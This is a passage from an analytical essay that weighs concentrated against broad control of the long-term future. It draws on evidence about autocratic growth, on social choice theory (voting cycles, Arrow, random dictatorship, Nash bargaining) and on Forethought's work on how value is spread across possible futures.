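| Type of government | Average annual growth |
|---|---|
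| Democracy | 2.40% |
| Institutionalised autocracy | 2.31% |
| Personalist autocracy | 1.37% |

Growth varied substantially more in both institutionalised and personalist autocracies than in democracies. Institutionalised autocracies come close to a mean-preserving spread relative to democracies, with similar average growth but more variation. Average growth in personalist autocracies, which are the closer model for control by one person or a few, differed more from that in democracies. A difference in growth of one percentage point a year compounds to 64% more income after fifty years.

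Blattman and colleagues checked the result with eight measures of autocracy and six of personalism, allowing for the tendency of countries to change their form of government during a slump. On five of the eight measures, autocracies in general grew significantly more slowly. Where a growth penalty appeared, it was concentrated in personalist regimes, which had some combination of low private investment, poor public services and more conflict. Knutsen likewise found that single-party autocracies grew faster than personalist ones. To his surprise, however, autocracies with stronger legislatures or larger groups of supporters did not grow faster than other autocracies, although they should have if sharing power were what helped.

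Average growth under autocracy is probably lower than the official average. Easterly and Pennings cite research that checked official growth figures against the brightness of countries' lights at night and found that autocracies systematically overstate growth. Measurement errors also add variance, so growth under autocrats may vary less than it appears to in the data.

### From national growth to the long-term future

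Economic growth is weak evidence of what a ruler cares about. An autocrat may want a rich country because wealth pays for an army, keeps supporters loyal or provides more to steal. Millemaci and colleagues used this fact to test whether differences in benevolence explain the wide range of growth rates. They reasoned that if some autocrats care unusually strongly about their people's welfare, their countries should also do unusually well in areas that a merely ambitious ruler would neglect.

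Millemaci and colleagues built a measure of "long-term benevolence" for more than 100 countries from 1960 to 2019. Its indicators include the priority given to health, education and other public goods, and signs of a systematic commitment to good decisions. Democracies scored higher in every decade, by more than 0.85 standard deviations after adjustment for other differences between countries. At every threshold score, the share of democracies that reached it was at least as large as the share of autocracies. So although growth varied more under autocracy, autocracies were no more likely to be exceptionally benevolent. They concluded that the fast-growing autocracies probably owed their growth to their regimes' self-interest.

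This result is more worrying for the high-variance argument than the growth figures are, because it concerns something closer to moral value and shows no sign of the good extreme. Autocracies may still differ from one another. Knutsen cites work in which the quality of education varied more among autocracies than among democracies, and both findings can be true if the extra variation is on the bad side. The measure is indirect, though, because it uses what countries achieve as evidence of what their governments want, so a benevolent ruler of a badly run state would score poorly. Strong results do occur without full democracy, as Singapore and Bhutan were among the high scorers outside the rich democracies in the 2010s.

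The rulers in all these studies were also much less powerful than a controller of the long-term future would be. They needed the support of soldiers, officials or party members, and they died. Mozambique could change course in 1986 because Machel's successor was free to abandon his policies. A study of leaders' deaths measures only effects that a successor can change, so it can't show how far outcomes would diverge if each ruler's choices were permanent.

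Other countries affected the results at both extremes. A poor country can grow very fast by adopting technology from richer countries, which helps to explain some of the "miracles". The worst leader on Easterly and Pennings's list is Raoul Cédras, the general who overthrew Haiti's elected president in 1991. Haiti's income per person fell by 7%, 8% and 15% in the next three years, largely because foreign governments responded to the coup with trade sanctions. Neither effect would apply under a ruler of the whole world, because there would be no other countries to supply technology or impose sanctions.

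## Whether collective decisions average people's values

Premise 3 of the high-variance argument is that many controllers' values blend into a middling future. The variance formulas for shared control depend on this assumption because they add up the results of separate shares. But a society could also share control by voting, bargaining or drawing lots, and some of these methods don't blend people's values.

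Suppose three groups must decide how to use the resources of many star systems. Hedonists, who make up 40% of the population, want to fill the systems with blissful experiences. Conservationists (35%) want to leave them as wilderness, and scholars (25%) want to use them in the pursuit of knowledge. Each group values using all the resources for its favourite purpose at 1, using half of them at 0.5, and so on, and places no value on the other groups' favourite purposes. A compromise, in which fairly happy and fairly learned people live among nature reserves, is worth 0.7 to everyone. These numbers measure each group's satisfaction, which may differ from how good the future would be by an independent moral standard.

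### Plurality and majority voting

Under plurality rule, each person votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins. If people vote for their favourites, the compromise gets no votes and bliss wins with 40%, the same outcome as if one hedonist ruled alone.

Plurality rule counts only voters' first choices. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, 34% of voters like one option best, and it wins because the other 66%, who like it least, split evenly between two alternatives. Tactical voting can correct this. If the conservationists and scholars expect to lose, they can both vote for the compromise, which then wins by 60% to 40%.

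Pairwise majority voting, which the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet advocated in 1785, compares the options two at a time. The compromise beats bliss by 60% to 40%, wilderness by 65% to 35% and knowledge by 75% to 25%, so it wins and everyone gets 0.7.

Now suppose the hedonists grow to 51% of the population, while the conservationists shrink to 29% and the scholars to 20%. Bliss beats the compromise by 51% to 49%, and the hedonists get everything under both voting rules. Compared with the compromise, each hedonist gains 0.3 and everyone else loses 0.7. Average satisfaction falls from 0.7 to 0.51.

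Majority rule maximises total satisfaction between two options only if everyone has the same amount at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that the total is highest when each person's vote is weighted in proportion to their stake, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. With weights of 0.3 for hedonists and 0.7 for everyone else, the compromise would win until the hedonists exceeded 70% of the population. Such a rule would need a trustworthy measure of people's stakes, and voters would have a reason to exaggerate theirs.

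Adding more decision-makers may also fail to reduce variance if they decide by majority vote. In the earlier example, where half of all people would create a future worth 0.8 and half one worth 0, a million people who divide control will almost certainly get close to 0.4. If an odd number of randomly chosen people instead vote on which of the two futures to create, the result is 0.8 or 0 with equal probability, so the variance is 0.16 whether there is one voter or a million and one.

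If 55% of people have good values, one randomly chosen ruler has a 55% chance of producing the good future. A majority of 101 randomly chosen voters has a chance of about 84%, and a majority of 1,001 has a chance above 99.9%. If only 45% have good values, the chances for the two electorates fall to about 16% and less than 0.1%. A larger electorate makes the outcome more predictable in both cases, but the outcome is still one of the extremes.

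### When voting finds the middle

Voting can lead to a moderate outcome when the options lie along a line. In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black proved that if each voter has a favourite point on the line and likes other points less the further they are from it, the median voter's favourite beats every alternative in a majority vote. Such preferences are now called single-peaked.

Suppose the only question is how much of the resources to leave as wilderness. Hedonists want none, scholars want 30% and conservationists want 100%. If the population lines up by preferred share, the person in the middle is a scholar, so the smallest group gets exactly what it wants. The average preferred share is 42.5%. If the conservationists wanted only 40%, the average would fall to 21.5%, but the winning share would still be 30%. If 51% of the population were hedonists, the median would drop to zero.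 The median depends on how many people want more or less than the person in the middle, not on how much more or less they want.

Black's result doesn't extend to choices that differ in more than one respect. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) offers a partial substitute, showing that under certain conditions no proposal can defeat the average voter's favourite if proposals need 64% of the vote to pass. Such a rule could protect an average once a society had adopted that average, but it doesn't guarantee that the society would adopt it.

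### Cycles and control of the agenda

Sometimes no option beats all the others. Suppose there is no compromise option and the groups do care about each other's favourites. Hedonists rank bliss first, then wilderness, then knowledge. Conservationists rank wilderness first, then knowledge, then bliss, and scholars rank knowledge first, then bliss, then wilderness. Bliss beats wilderness by 65% to 35%, wilderness beats knowledge by 75% to 25%, and knowledge beats bliss by 60% to 40%. Condorcet discovered that majority preferences can form a cycle like this even when every individual's ranking is consistent.

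A chairperson who sets the order of voting can then choose the result, provided that people vote sincerely. If the first vote is between wilderness and knowledge, wilderness wins, then loses the second vote to bliss. Whichever option the chairperson saves for last will win. The chairperson therefore has as much power over these three options as a dictator, even though everyone has a vote.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. He considered methods of combining individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking, and showed that none can meet all of these conditions:

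- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group's ranking is complete and free of cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except the second. Arrow's theorem applies only to methods that use rankings alone. If we can compare how strongly different people feel, some methods meet the equivalent conditions. Cycles may also be less common than the theorem suggests. They are likely in a large electorate if every possible ranking is equally common, but even small, systematic departures from this can make them much rarer.

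Decisions about dividing resources are especially prone to cycles. Suppose the three groups start with shares of 40%, 35% and 25%. The conservationists and scholars, who together make up 60% of voters, can vote to take the hedonists' share and raise their own to 55% and 45%. The hedonists can then offer the scholars 60% and keep 40%, which leaves the conservationists with nothing and a reason to make their own offer. The original compromise would stop this cycle because it is worth 0.7 to everyone, and no two groups can both get more than that by sharing the resources between them. If it were worth less than 0.5, any two groups could do better by splitting everything equally.

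McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when options differ in several dimensions, a majority cycle can generally be expected to include virtually all of them. Whoever controls the agenda could therefore lead voters through a series of majority votes to almost any outcome, including one that everybody likes less than some available alternative.

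This power has limits in practice. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, point out that McKelvey's agenda-setter must know everyone's preferences and be able to propose as many options as needed, and that voters must vote sincerely and act on even the slightest preference. Normal parliamentary procedure also includes the status quo in the last vote, so a proposal must beat it directly to win.

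Feld and colleagues also showed that moving an outcome towards the centre of opinion is much easier than moving it away. In two dimensions, each voter's favourite outcome is a point on a plane, and a median line has no more than half of these points on either side. The smallest circle that touches every median line marks the centre. When the circle is small, an agenda-setter needs a long series of votes, often swinging wildly from one side to the other, to move the outcome far from it. Feld and colleagues therefore expect plausible procedures to end near the centre. This supports premise 3 for an electorate whose opinions cluster around a middle position. The support is weaker when the electorate consists of three distant camps, none of them a majority, because the circle is then large.

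### Dividing resources and drawing lots

If each group controls resources in proportion to its numbers, 40% go to bliss, 35% to wilderness and 25% to knowledge. The outcome is worth 0.40 to the hedonists, 0.35 to the conservationists and 0.25 to the scholars. If the hedonists grow to 51%, the values become 0.51, 0.29 and 0.20, so a narrow majority for one group doesn't leave the others with nothing. This division fits premise 3 best because, if value adds up across star systems, the outcome is worth, by any moral standard, the weighted average of what the three uses would be worth on their own.

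The average isn't necessarily attractive, since every group would prefer the compromise. Division even leaves people slightly less satisfied on average than giving everything to the hedonists would (0.345 compared with 0.40), because each person values only what their own group does with its share.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, examine the same rule for one person who is torn between moral theories. Under this rule, someone with 40% confidence in a theory spends 40% of their resources as that theory recommends. They raise two problems that also apply to groups. First, some choices can't be divided, such as whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others or, for a society, whether to send out settlers it could never call back.

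The second problem is that the shares can cancel each other out. In one of their cases, a donor is equally torn between the view that additional births are good and the view that they are bad. Half of the money goes to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, and the population stays the same. On both views, it would have been better to spend the money on mosquito nets to prevent malaria.

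Drawing lots also gives each group influence in proportion to its size. Under the first scheme in Gibbard (1977), *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, everyone's ballot goes into a hat, and one drawn at random decides the outcome. Economists call this a random dictatorship. Bliss has a 40% chance of winning, so the draw has an expected value of 0.40 to the hedonists. It is worth 0.35 to the conservationists and 0.25 to the scholars, the same as under division by head.

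Each group is certain of what it will get under division, but under the lottery it gets either 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.24 for the hedonists, about 0.23 for the conservationists and about 0.19 for the scholars. Replacing division with the lottery is a mean-preserving spread, and so is handing everyone's shares to one randomly chosen ruler, which is the same change. In its purest form, the high-variance argument is therefore about the choice between these two rules, not between one ruler and a democracy that decides by majority vote.

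People don't treat the two rules as equivalent even when their expected values match. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, doubt that donors who like to split their money between two causes would be just as happy to flip a suitably weighted coin to decide which cause gets all of it. They suggest that either the value of the donations doesn't grow in proportion to the money or splitting isn't really better.

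A considerable advantage of random dictatorship is that nobody can gain by lying about their preferences. Any voting rule that doesn't use chance and can produce three or more outcomes is either dictatorial or open to such manipulation. Gibbard proved that allowing chance helps only a little, because any rule that is safe from manipulation and never selects an option when everyone prefers another must choose a dictator by lottery.

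He also proved that such a lottery sometimes gives everyone worse prospects than some alternative would. In the example, all three groups prefer the compromise to the draw. They even prefer another of the schemes Gibbard calls unattractive, which picks two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. The compromise then wins half the time, bliss a third and wilderness a sixth, which gives the three groups expected values of 0.68, 0.52 and 0.35.

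Gibbard's proof applies to voters who rank every option without ties, but each of the three groups is indifferent between the other groups' favourites. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no version of the lottery that handles ties is both efficient and safe from manipulation, even under a much weaker definition of safety.

### Bargaining

Unlike the losers of a vote, who have to accept the result, each party to a bargain can refuse. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two equally skilled and fully informed people would agree to. He assumed, among other things, that they wouldn't settle for a deal if another would be better for both, and that people in symmetrical positions would gain equally. From these conditions he derived that the bargainers choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains, where each gain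 is the improvement over having no agreement.

For groups of different sizes, a standard extension raises each group's gain to the power of its share of the population before multiplying. If nobody gets anything without an agreement, the product is 0.7 for the compromise, about 0.34 for division by head, and 0 if one group takes everything, because the other groups gain nothing. No mixture of the four uses has a higher product than the compromise.

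The groups put all the resources into the compromise as long as none of them exceeds 70% of the population, so nothing changes when the hedonists reach 51%. Above 70%, the outcome changes gradually. With 80% hedonists, a third of the resources go to bliss and the rest to the compromise. This split is worth 0.8 to the hedonists and 0.47 to everyone else.

The result of bargaining depends heavily on what happens if the parties don't reach an agreement. If the decision would then go to a majority vote, 51% of the population can get everything by refusing to negotiate, so bargaining doesn't protect the minority. If resources would instead be divided equally per person, the bargain gives about 99% of them to the compromise and the remaining 1% to bliss. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* adds that timing matters. Many people's wants might take few resources to satisfy today, but once those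 people are very rich, their remaining wants may grow in proportion to resources and be much harder to accommodate.

The result also depends on whether the parties bargain over issues separately or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a person who is equally torn between two moral theories and faces two decisions, one that matters much more to the first theory and one that matters much more to the second. If the theories bargain over each decision separately, they settle both by a coin flip, and each has an expected value of 0. If they bargain over both together, each gets its way on the decision that matters more to it, for a value of 9 out of a possible 10. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this dependence as a weakness of bargaining because there is no privileged way to divide a situation into separate decisions. They tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least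 one version of maximising expected moral value.

### How much strength of feeling counts

The table shows how much the hedonists, conservationists and scholars, in that order, value each rule's outcome. These values hold if people vote sincerely and bargainers get nothing without an agreement.

| Rule | Groups of 40%, 35% and 25% | Groups of 51%, 29% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
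| Pairwise majority | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Division by head | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.51, 0.29, 0.20 |
| Random dictator (expected values) | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.51, 0.29, 0.20 |
| Nash bargaining | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 |

Only division by head produces an average. Random dictatorship produces the same average in expectation, but a single winner takes everything. Plurality and majority voting also pick winners, and a majority's winner may be a compromise or one group's favourite. Bargaining can produce a compromise too, which is a fourth use of the resources rather than an average of the groups' favourites. By an independent moral standard, it could be better or worse than all three favourites.

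Suppose the compromise were worth only 0.01 to everyone. It would still win every pairwise vote with the original groups, because 60% or more would prefer 0.01 to 0. Majority voting would then give everyone almost nothing, a far worse result than the middling future in premise 3. Nash bargaining accounts for how strongly each group prefers one option to another, so the groups would reject this compromise and divide the resources in proportion to their size instead.

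None of the five rules gives a group more weight for caring more. If everything were worth ten times as much to the scholars, their favourite outcome would have the highest total value, averaging 2.5 per person across the whole population, compared with about 2.3 for the compromise. But every rule would still produce the same outcome. Even the bargain would stay the same, because the product of gains would grow by the same factor for every possible deal. Arrow would not have called this a defect, since he thought comparing the strength of different people's preferences was meaningless.

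### Wants and best guesses

The votes discussed so far express what people want. Votes could instead express people's best guesses about what is right, and Forethought warns that a procedure designed for one purpose can give very different results from one designed for the other. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, trace the distinction to an old debate about whether political outcomes should be fair or correct.

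Condorcet's jury theorem is the classic argument that voting can find the correct answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and voters' errors are independent. A majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. The arithmetic is the same as in the example of voters with good values.

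List and Goodin extended the theorem to more than two options, so it can be applied to the three groups. Suppose that exactly one of bliss, wilderness and knowledge is the right use of the resources, and that each person has a 40% chance of identifying it and a 30% chance of choosing each of the others. If 1,000 people judge independently and split 400, 350 and 250, bliss is about 1.8 million times as likely to be right as wilderness. The compromise looked sensible when this split reflected what people wanted, but if the votes are judgments about what is right, the same split is overwhelming evidence for bliss.

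The calculation depends on the assumption that people's judgments are independent. If everyone copies a few opinion leaders, the majority is no more reliable than those few. People who reason separately from the same evidence also make the same mistake when that evidence is misleading. If the evidence is misleading one time in five, even an enormous electorate can't be right more than 80% of the time. On moral questions, the shared evidence would include intuitions that people absorb from the same culture, and a bias in these would be hard to detect.

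The theorem also requires a correct answer that votes can be evidence of. Moral realists can accept that there is one, but on the simplest subjectivist view, other people's votes are evidence only of what those people prefer. Even if there is a correct answer, voters may have aims other than finding it, such as showing loyalty to their social group.

If each person is right only 45% of the time, a larger electorate is more likely to be wrong, and the majority in a group of 1,001 is almost always wrong. Dividing the resources among the same people would still give about 45% of the resources to those who judged correctly.

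## How unequally value is spread across possible futures

Gambles define the 0-to-1 scale, so the value of a middling future is also the chance of success above which it is worth risking for a best feasible one. Suppose broad control would certainly lead to a future worth 0.8, while concentrated control would lead to either a best feasible future or one worth 0. Concentrated control is the better bet only if its chance of success is above 80%. If broad control would lead to a future worth only 0.01, a 2% chance is enough.

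Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* makes the main case that middling futures are worth little. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "easygoing" if many likely futures are mostly-great by its standards, and "fussy" if very few are (say, less than 1%). "Likely" here means likely if nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcomes. They conclude that most plausible views are fussy.

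### One serious flaw can be enough

For most of history since the invention of farming, people lived with slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, and often even the victims didn't see them as wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill think today's world also falls far short on most moral views, though for different reasons. Cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die each year from preventable diseases, opponents of abortion to more than 70 million abortions a year, and environmentalists to the destruction of ecosystems.

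Wealth and freedom wouldn't necessarily correct such flaws, because a society could be entirely content with them. Suppose a future society could build machines that do nothing but experience bliss. If only conscious experience matters, a society that prefers friendship, art and achievement wastes resources that could have supported far more happiness. If knowledge and friendship matter too, a galaxy full of blissful machines lacks almost everything of value.

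Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of a future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1, to show how much value one mistake could destroy. In an example from Forethought, a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The scores average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021.

Now suppose there are five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor still averages 0.5, but the mean value of the future is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48, about fourteen times as much. The table shows how the distribution changes as the number of factors grows. The last column counts futures at least half as good as one at the 99.99th percentile.

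| Factors | Mean value | Median value | Value at the 99.99th percentile | Mostly-great futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.6% |

Some familiar goods seem to depend on many factors multiplied together. Wealth is distributed roughly as it would be if it were the product of many independent factors. Someone with severe depression whose life is otherwise going well may be closer in wellbeing to the average person than to the happiest.

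The result depends heavily on assuming that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to answer one moral question correctly might well get the others right too. If the five scores were always identical, 13% of futures would be mostly-great instead of 0.6%. The range of scores also matters, since the mean value would be 0.24 if no score could fall below 0.5. The model shows how a few mistakes could remove most of a future's value, but it doesn't estimate how likely people are to make them.

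### Linear views and the best uses of resources

Humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, such as total utilitarianism, an ideal society that never left the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, assuming nobody else put the other galaxies to extremely good use. A common-sense utopia around a single star would achieve far less.

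Reaching all the galaxies wouldn't be enough either, because some uses of resources may produce much more value per unit than others. A civilisation that used every galaxy at a thousandth of the best possible efficiency would have a value of only about 0.001.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the distribution of efficiency, or value per unit of resources, to be fat-tailed. On a linear view, each parcel of resources contributes to the total independently, so some arrangement of matter must be the most efficient, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. That arrangement might be as large as a planet or as small as a computer the size of a sugar cube running a brief experience of bliss. They argue that most other arrangements would produce much less value per unit.

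Some evidence that value varies widely comes from reports of human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But a factor of two is much smaller than a factor of a thousand.

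Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) is more cautious. It discusses some evidence against the claim that the most efficient uses of resources produce, on average, over a thousand times as much value per unit as the other beneficial uses that are likely. The perceived intensity of light, sound and weight grows only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may follow a similar rule. Most people would also hesitate to give up ten years as good as their best experiences for a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years.

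However, human preferences may be a poor guide to what other minds could feel. An animal can lose all its future reproductive success within minutes, but it can't gain nearly as much in so short a time. This may explain why terrible pain is easier to cause in humans than equally intense joy. Minds with a different history might feel joy as intense as our worst pain. Forethought ends up undecided about the thousandfold claim.

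This uncertainty greatly affects the odds a controller would need for the bet to have a higher expected value than broad control. Suppose a broadly controlled civilisation used all its resources in ordinary good ways. If those ways were a tenth as efficient as the best, a controller would need more than a 10% chance of finding and choosing the best use. If they were a thousandth as efficient, a chance above 0.1% would be enough.

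### Which bounded views value the middle

Many people reject an implication of linear views, which rank a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. One response is to adopt a bounded view, on which value has an upper limit. If a modest civilisation could get close to that limit, middling futures would be worth nearly as much as the best ones.

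The effect of a limit on value depends on what the limit applies to. Suppose that x units of good things have a value of x/(x + 1), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it, and that humanity could create up to 100 units. In an otherwise empty universe, 50 units would achieve 99% of the value of 100. But if the limit applies to the whole universe and alien civilisations have already created a million units, adding 50 units would increase the total value by almost exactly half as much as adding 100, because a small enough section of any smooth curve is nearly straight. This kind of bounded view is therefore linear in practice if the universe contains a great deal of alien life.

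To avoid this, the limit could apply only to the difference humanity makes. But such a view can, strangely, rank one option above another even though the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value, and a better chance of reaching some levels.

It also has to combine good and bad things somehow. One method applies the curve to each separately and subtracts the results, while the other subtracts first and applies the curve to what remains. With the curve x/(x + 1), they rank these two outcomes differently:

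| Outcome | Counted separately | Counted jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units of good, 1 unit of bad | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| 5 units of good, no bad | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Counting goods and bads separately makes the value of a huge civilisation extremely sensitive to small amounts of bad. Suppose that a good society around one star is already halfway to the upper limit on value, and that an equally large amount of bad is halfway to the lower limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if a civilisation then fills all 10²² reachable stars but devotes just one of them to something terrible, its value can't exceed half of the maximum. The same fraction of today's roughly $400 trillion in global wealth is four millionths of a cent.

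If the good and the bad in a future each have a limit on how much they can count, concentrated control can look surprisingly good. Suppose one person in a million would use their resources to create suffering, and everyone else would create only good things. If eight billion people divide the stars equally, about 8,000 of them will fill 10¹⁶ stars between them with suffering. That is enough to bring the bad close to its limit, as the good already is, so the two cancel out and the total is near 0. A single randomly chosen controller would almost certainly create a future worth nearly 1, the maximum.

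The advantage disappears if twice as much suffering is always twice as bad, however much there is. The expected amount of suffering is then 10¹⁶ stars' worth under either kind of control. Broad control could also do much better if people agreed to ban creating suffering.

A limit on how bad a future can be is hard to defend, since it implies that expanding a terrible future tenfold could make it hardly any worse. But views that limit only how good a future can be tend to favour extinction. Forethought calculates that if a common-sense utopia is close to the upper limit, a chance above about one in 10²² of someone filling the reachable universe with suffering would make humanity's survival bad in expectation.

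The only easygoing views that Moorhouse and MacAskill identify put a low upper limit on the difference humanity makes and count good and bad jointly. These views may favour extinction if value has no lower limit or a very distant one. They also imply that if a million galaxies of suffering were exactly balanced by galaxies of happiness, for a total of 0, adding a common-sense utopia around one more star would produce a mostly-great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that implausible. Someone who accepts this result has a strong reason to turn down the bet, because an ordinary good future would already have most of the value available.

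### Diminishing returns to copies

MacAskill's *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026) develops a different kind of bounded view, on which the value of an experience depends partly on how many similar ones exist. On most standard theories, the ideal future consists almost entirely of copies of whatever life or experience produces the most wellbeing per unit of resources. MacAskill seeks an alternative because he thinks a varied world of excellent lives is better, even if every life in it is slightly less happy.

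MacAskill compares the possible kinds of experience to the hues on a dark colour wheel. Each good experience lights up its own hue and those nearby, but extra light adds little where the wheel is already bright. The value of the world is the total brightness of the wheel, minus a similar total for bad experiences. In a toy version with nine cells, copies of a single experience are worth less than 6 in total, while a varied world can approach 9. In the full theory, one kind of experience would light only a tiny part of the wheel.

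A controller who filled the universe with one favourite experience would therefore miss most of the available value, even if that experience were the best possible. Two controllers with favourites on opposite sides of the toy wheel could together create a value of nearly 9, although neither could reach 6 alone. On this view, dividing control among people with different tastes can create more value than the average of what each would have created alone. A single controller who cared about variety could achieve the same result, but barely pleasant experiences could never achieve the wheel's full value, however varied they were.

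MacAskill suggests that value should grow almost linearly with the number of near-copies until that number is astronomical. Ordinary choices would then look much as they do on a linear view, and variety would become decisive only at the scale of the long-term future.

One criticism of the view, on Forethought's newsletter site, is that once existing kinds of experience are common enough, a single person's tiny but novel pleasure could outweigh the perfect bliss of a great many people. Similarly, adding more suffering of an already common kind could hardly lower the total. MacAskill considers the view's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it.

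### Being unsure which view is right

The earlier comparison of a safety-focused and an upside-focused option used three views: linear, bounded above and below, and bounded above only. Someone who gives these views equal weight needs a common scale to average them. If the gap between extinction and a best feasible future counts as equally large on all three, the safety-focused option has an average value of 0.53 and the upside-focused option has an average value of −333.

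Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this scale because it depends on the size of the universe. From about the 1920s, astronomers discovered that the part of the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using this scale would have had to cut the weight they gave the linear view by the same factor, just because there was more to gain.

Another method compares the views in pairs. The linear view and the one bounded only above agree about how bad suffering is, so the worst feasible future should count as −10,000 on both. The best feasible future is then worth 10,000 on the linear view. The two bounded views agree about good futures, so their values for those futures stay the same. The upside-focused option then averages about 1,667 and the safety-focused one about 167. A third method, which gives each view's values the same variance across a fixed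 set of outcomes, slightly favours the safety-focused option. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no firm conclusion about which option is better. The same moral beliefs can therefore support or oppose the gamble, depending on how the views are put on a common scale, which philosophers haven't settled.

### Rare among possible futures, or rare among likely ones

The "moral power laws" hypothesis is a stronger version of the claim about fat tails. Under this hypothesis, moral value follows a power law across the things people want to create or preserve, even after weighting them by how strongly people want them. In a power law, the share of cases above a given value falls by a constant factor each time that value doubles. A few things people want would then matter far more than everything else.

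One argument for the hypothesis is based on brain size. The neurons in one human brain could instead make up about 430 rat brains or part of a much larger mind. It would be a remarkable coincidence if human-sized brains produced the most value per neuron, yet people are fond of human minds and have little interest in the alternatives. As technology lets people create more kinds of minds, the gap between what they like and what matters most could grow.

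The argument doesn't establish a power law specifically, since many other distributions also have rare, very high values. Physical limits presumably cap how much value a given amount of matter can produce. Even if the hypothesis is true, a future worth a millionth as much as the best one could be far better than the world today.

A more serious objection is that a good outcome can be rare among the possibilities and still be likely. Forethought points out that very few arrangements of matter are working cars, but General Motors makes cars reliably. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* makes the same point about powered flight, which is common because engineers aimed at it. If enough people could recognise the best future and aimed at it, its rarity would hardly matter.

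This objection works best against arguments that count every possible arrangement of matter. The moral power laws hypothesis already weights things by how much people want them, so it accounts for people aiming at what they want. It is still vulnerable if people's wants would improve on reflection, which is a separate question.

### Whether futures fall into two groups

Some longtermists go further and expect almost every future to be either excellent or nearly worthless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply in this way. If they do, there would be no middling future for broad control to produce, so premise 3 of the high-variance argument would be false. The choice would then depend on whether concentrated or broad control is more likely to lead to an excellent future.

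Forethought examines three possible reasons for expecting such a division. The first is that any decent civilisation might eventually reach the best future, which depends on whether powerful people would discover what is good and also care about it. The second is that value might have a low upper limit, but this faces the problems with bounded views. The third is that the best uses of resources might be vastly better than all others, but it is uncertain whether value has such fat tails.

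Even if only the best use of resources has any real value, the future could have intermediate value, because different groups could control different parts of space. If those who chose the best use held 30% of the resources, the future would be worth about 30% as much as the best possible one, and a small increase in their share would make it slightly better. This argument holds as long as people divide the resources. If they instead chose a single use for everything by majority vote, the result could still be all or nothing.

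Forethought also argues that someone who gives some weight to a two-group distribution and some to a smooth one should expect a mixture of the two, which includes intermediate values. This argument could fail if the best futures were so much better on the two-group theory that they dominated the average. But the same reasoning would give even more weight to theories with still more extreme best cases, until the expected value had no finite limit.

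The dispute affects decisions about concentrated control. In one of Forethought's examples, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0, but would entrench authoritarian rule and make the future 5% less valuable. If the future would otherwise be worth 1, its expected value is 0.95 with the government and 0.99 without it. Someone who thought only about avoiding catastrophe would still choose the government.

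### A narrow target for every controller

When excellent futures are rare, middling ones are worth less, but any given controller is also less likely to produce an excellent one. In the five-factor model, these effects can cancel out exactly. Suppose each person's values would score between 0 and 1 on every factor, with all scores equally likely and independent. If a very large number of people share control and each factor settles at their average score of 0.5, the future is worth 0.031. A future controlled by one randomly chosen person has the same expected value, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means.

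Concentrating control is then a mean-preserving spread: it leaves the expected value unchanged but makes the outcome more variable. The single controller does worse than the blend about 73% of the time. Its median result is 0.009, and it has a 0.6% chance of producing a mostly-great future. Adding more factors lowers the value of the blend and the controller's expected value by the same proportion.

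The averages differ if people's scores on the factors are related. If each person scores equally well on all five factors, a single controller has an expected value of 0.17, more than five times that of the blend. Blending is better if strength on one factor comes with weakness on another. For example, with two factors, if each person's score on the second is 1 minus their score on the first, a single controller has an expected value of 0.17 and the blend is worth 0.25. The case for concentrated control therefore depends on whether people with some good values tend to have the others too, which can't be determined from the shape of the distribution of futures.

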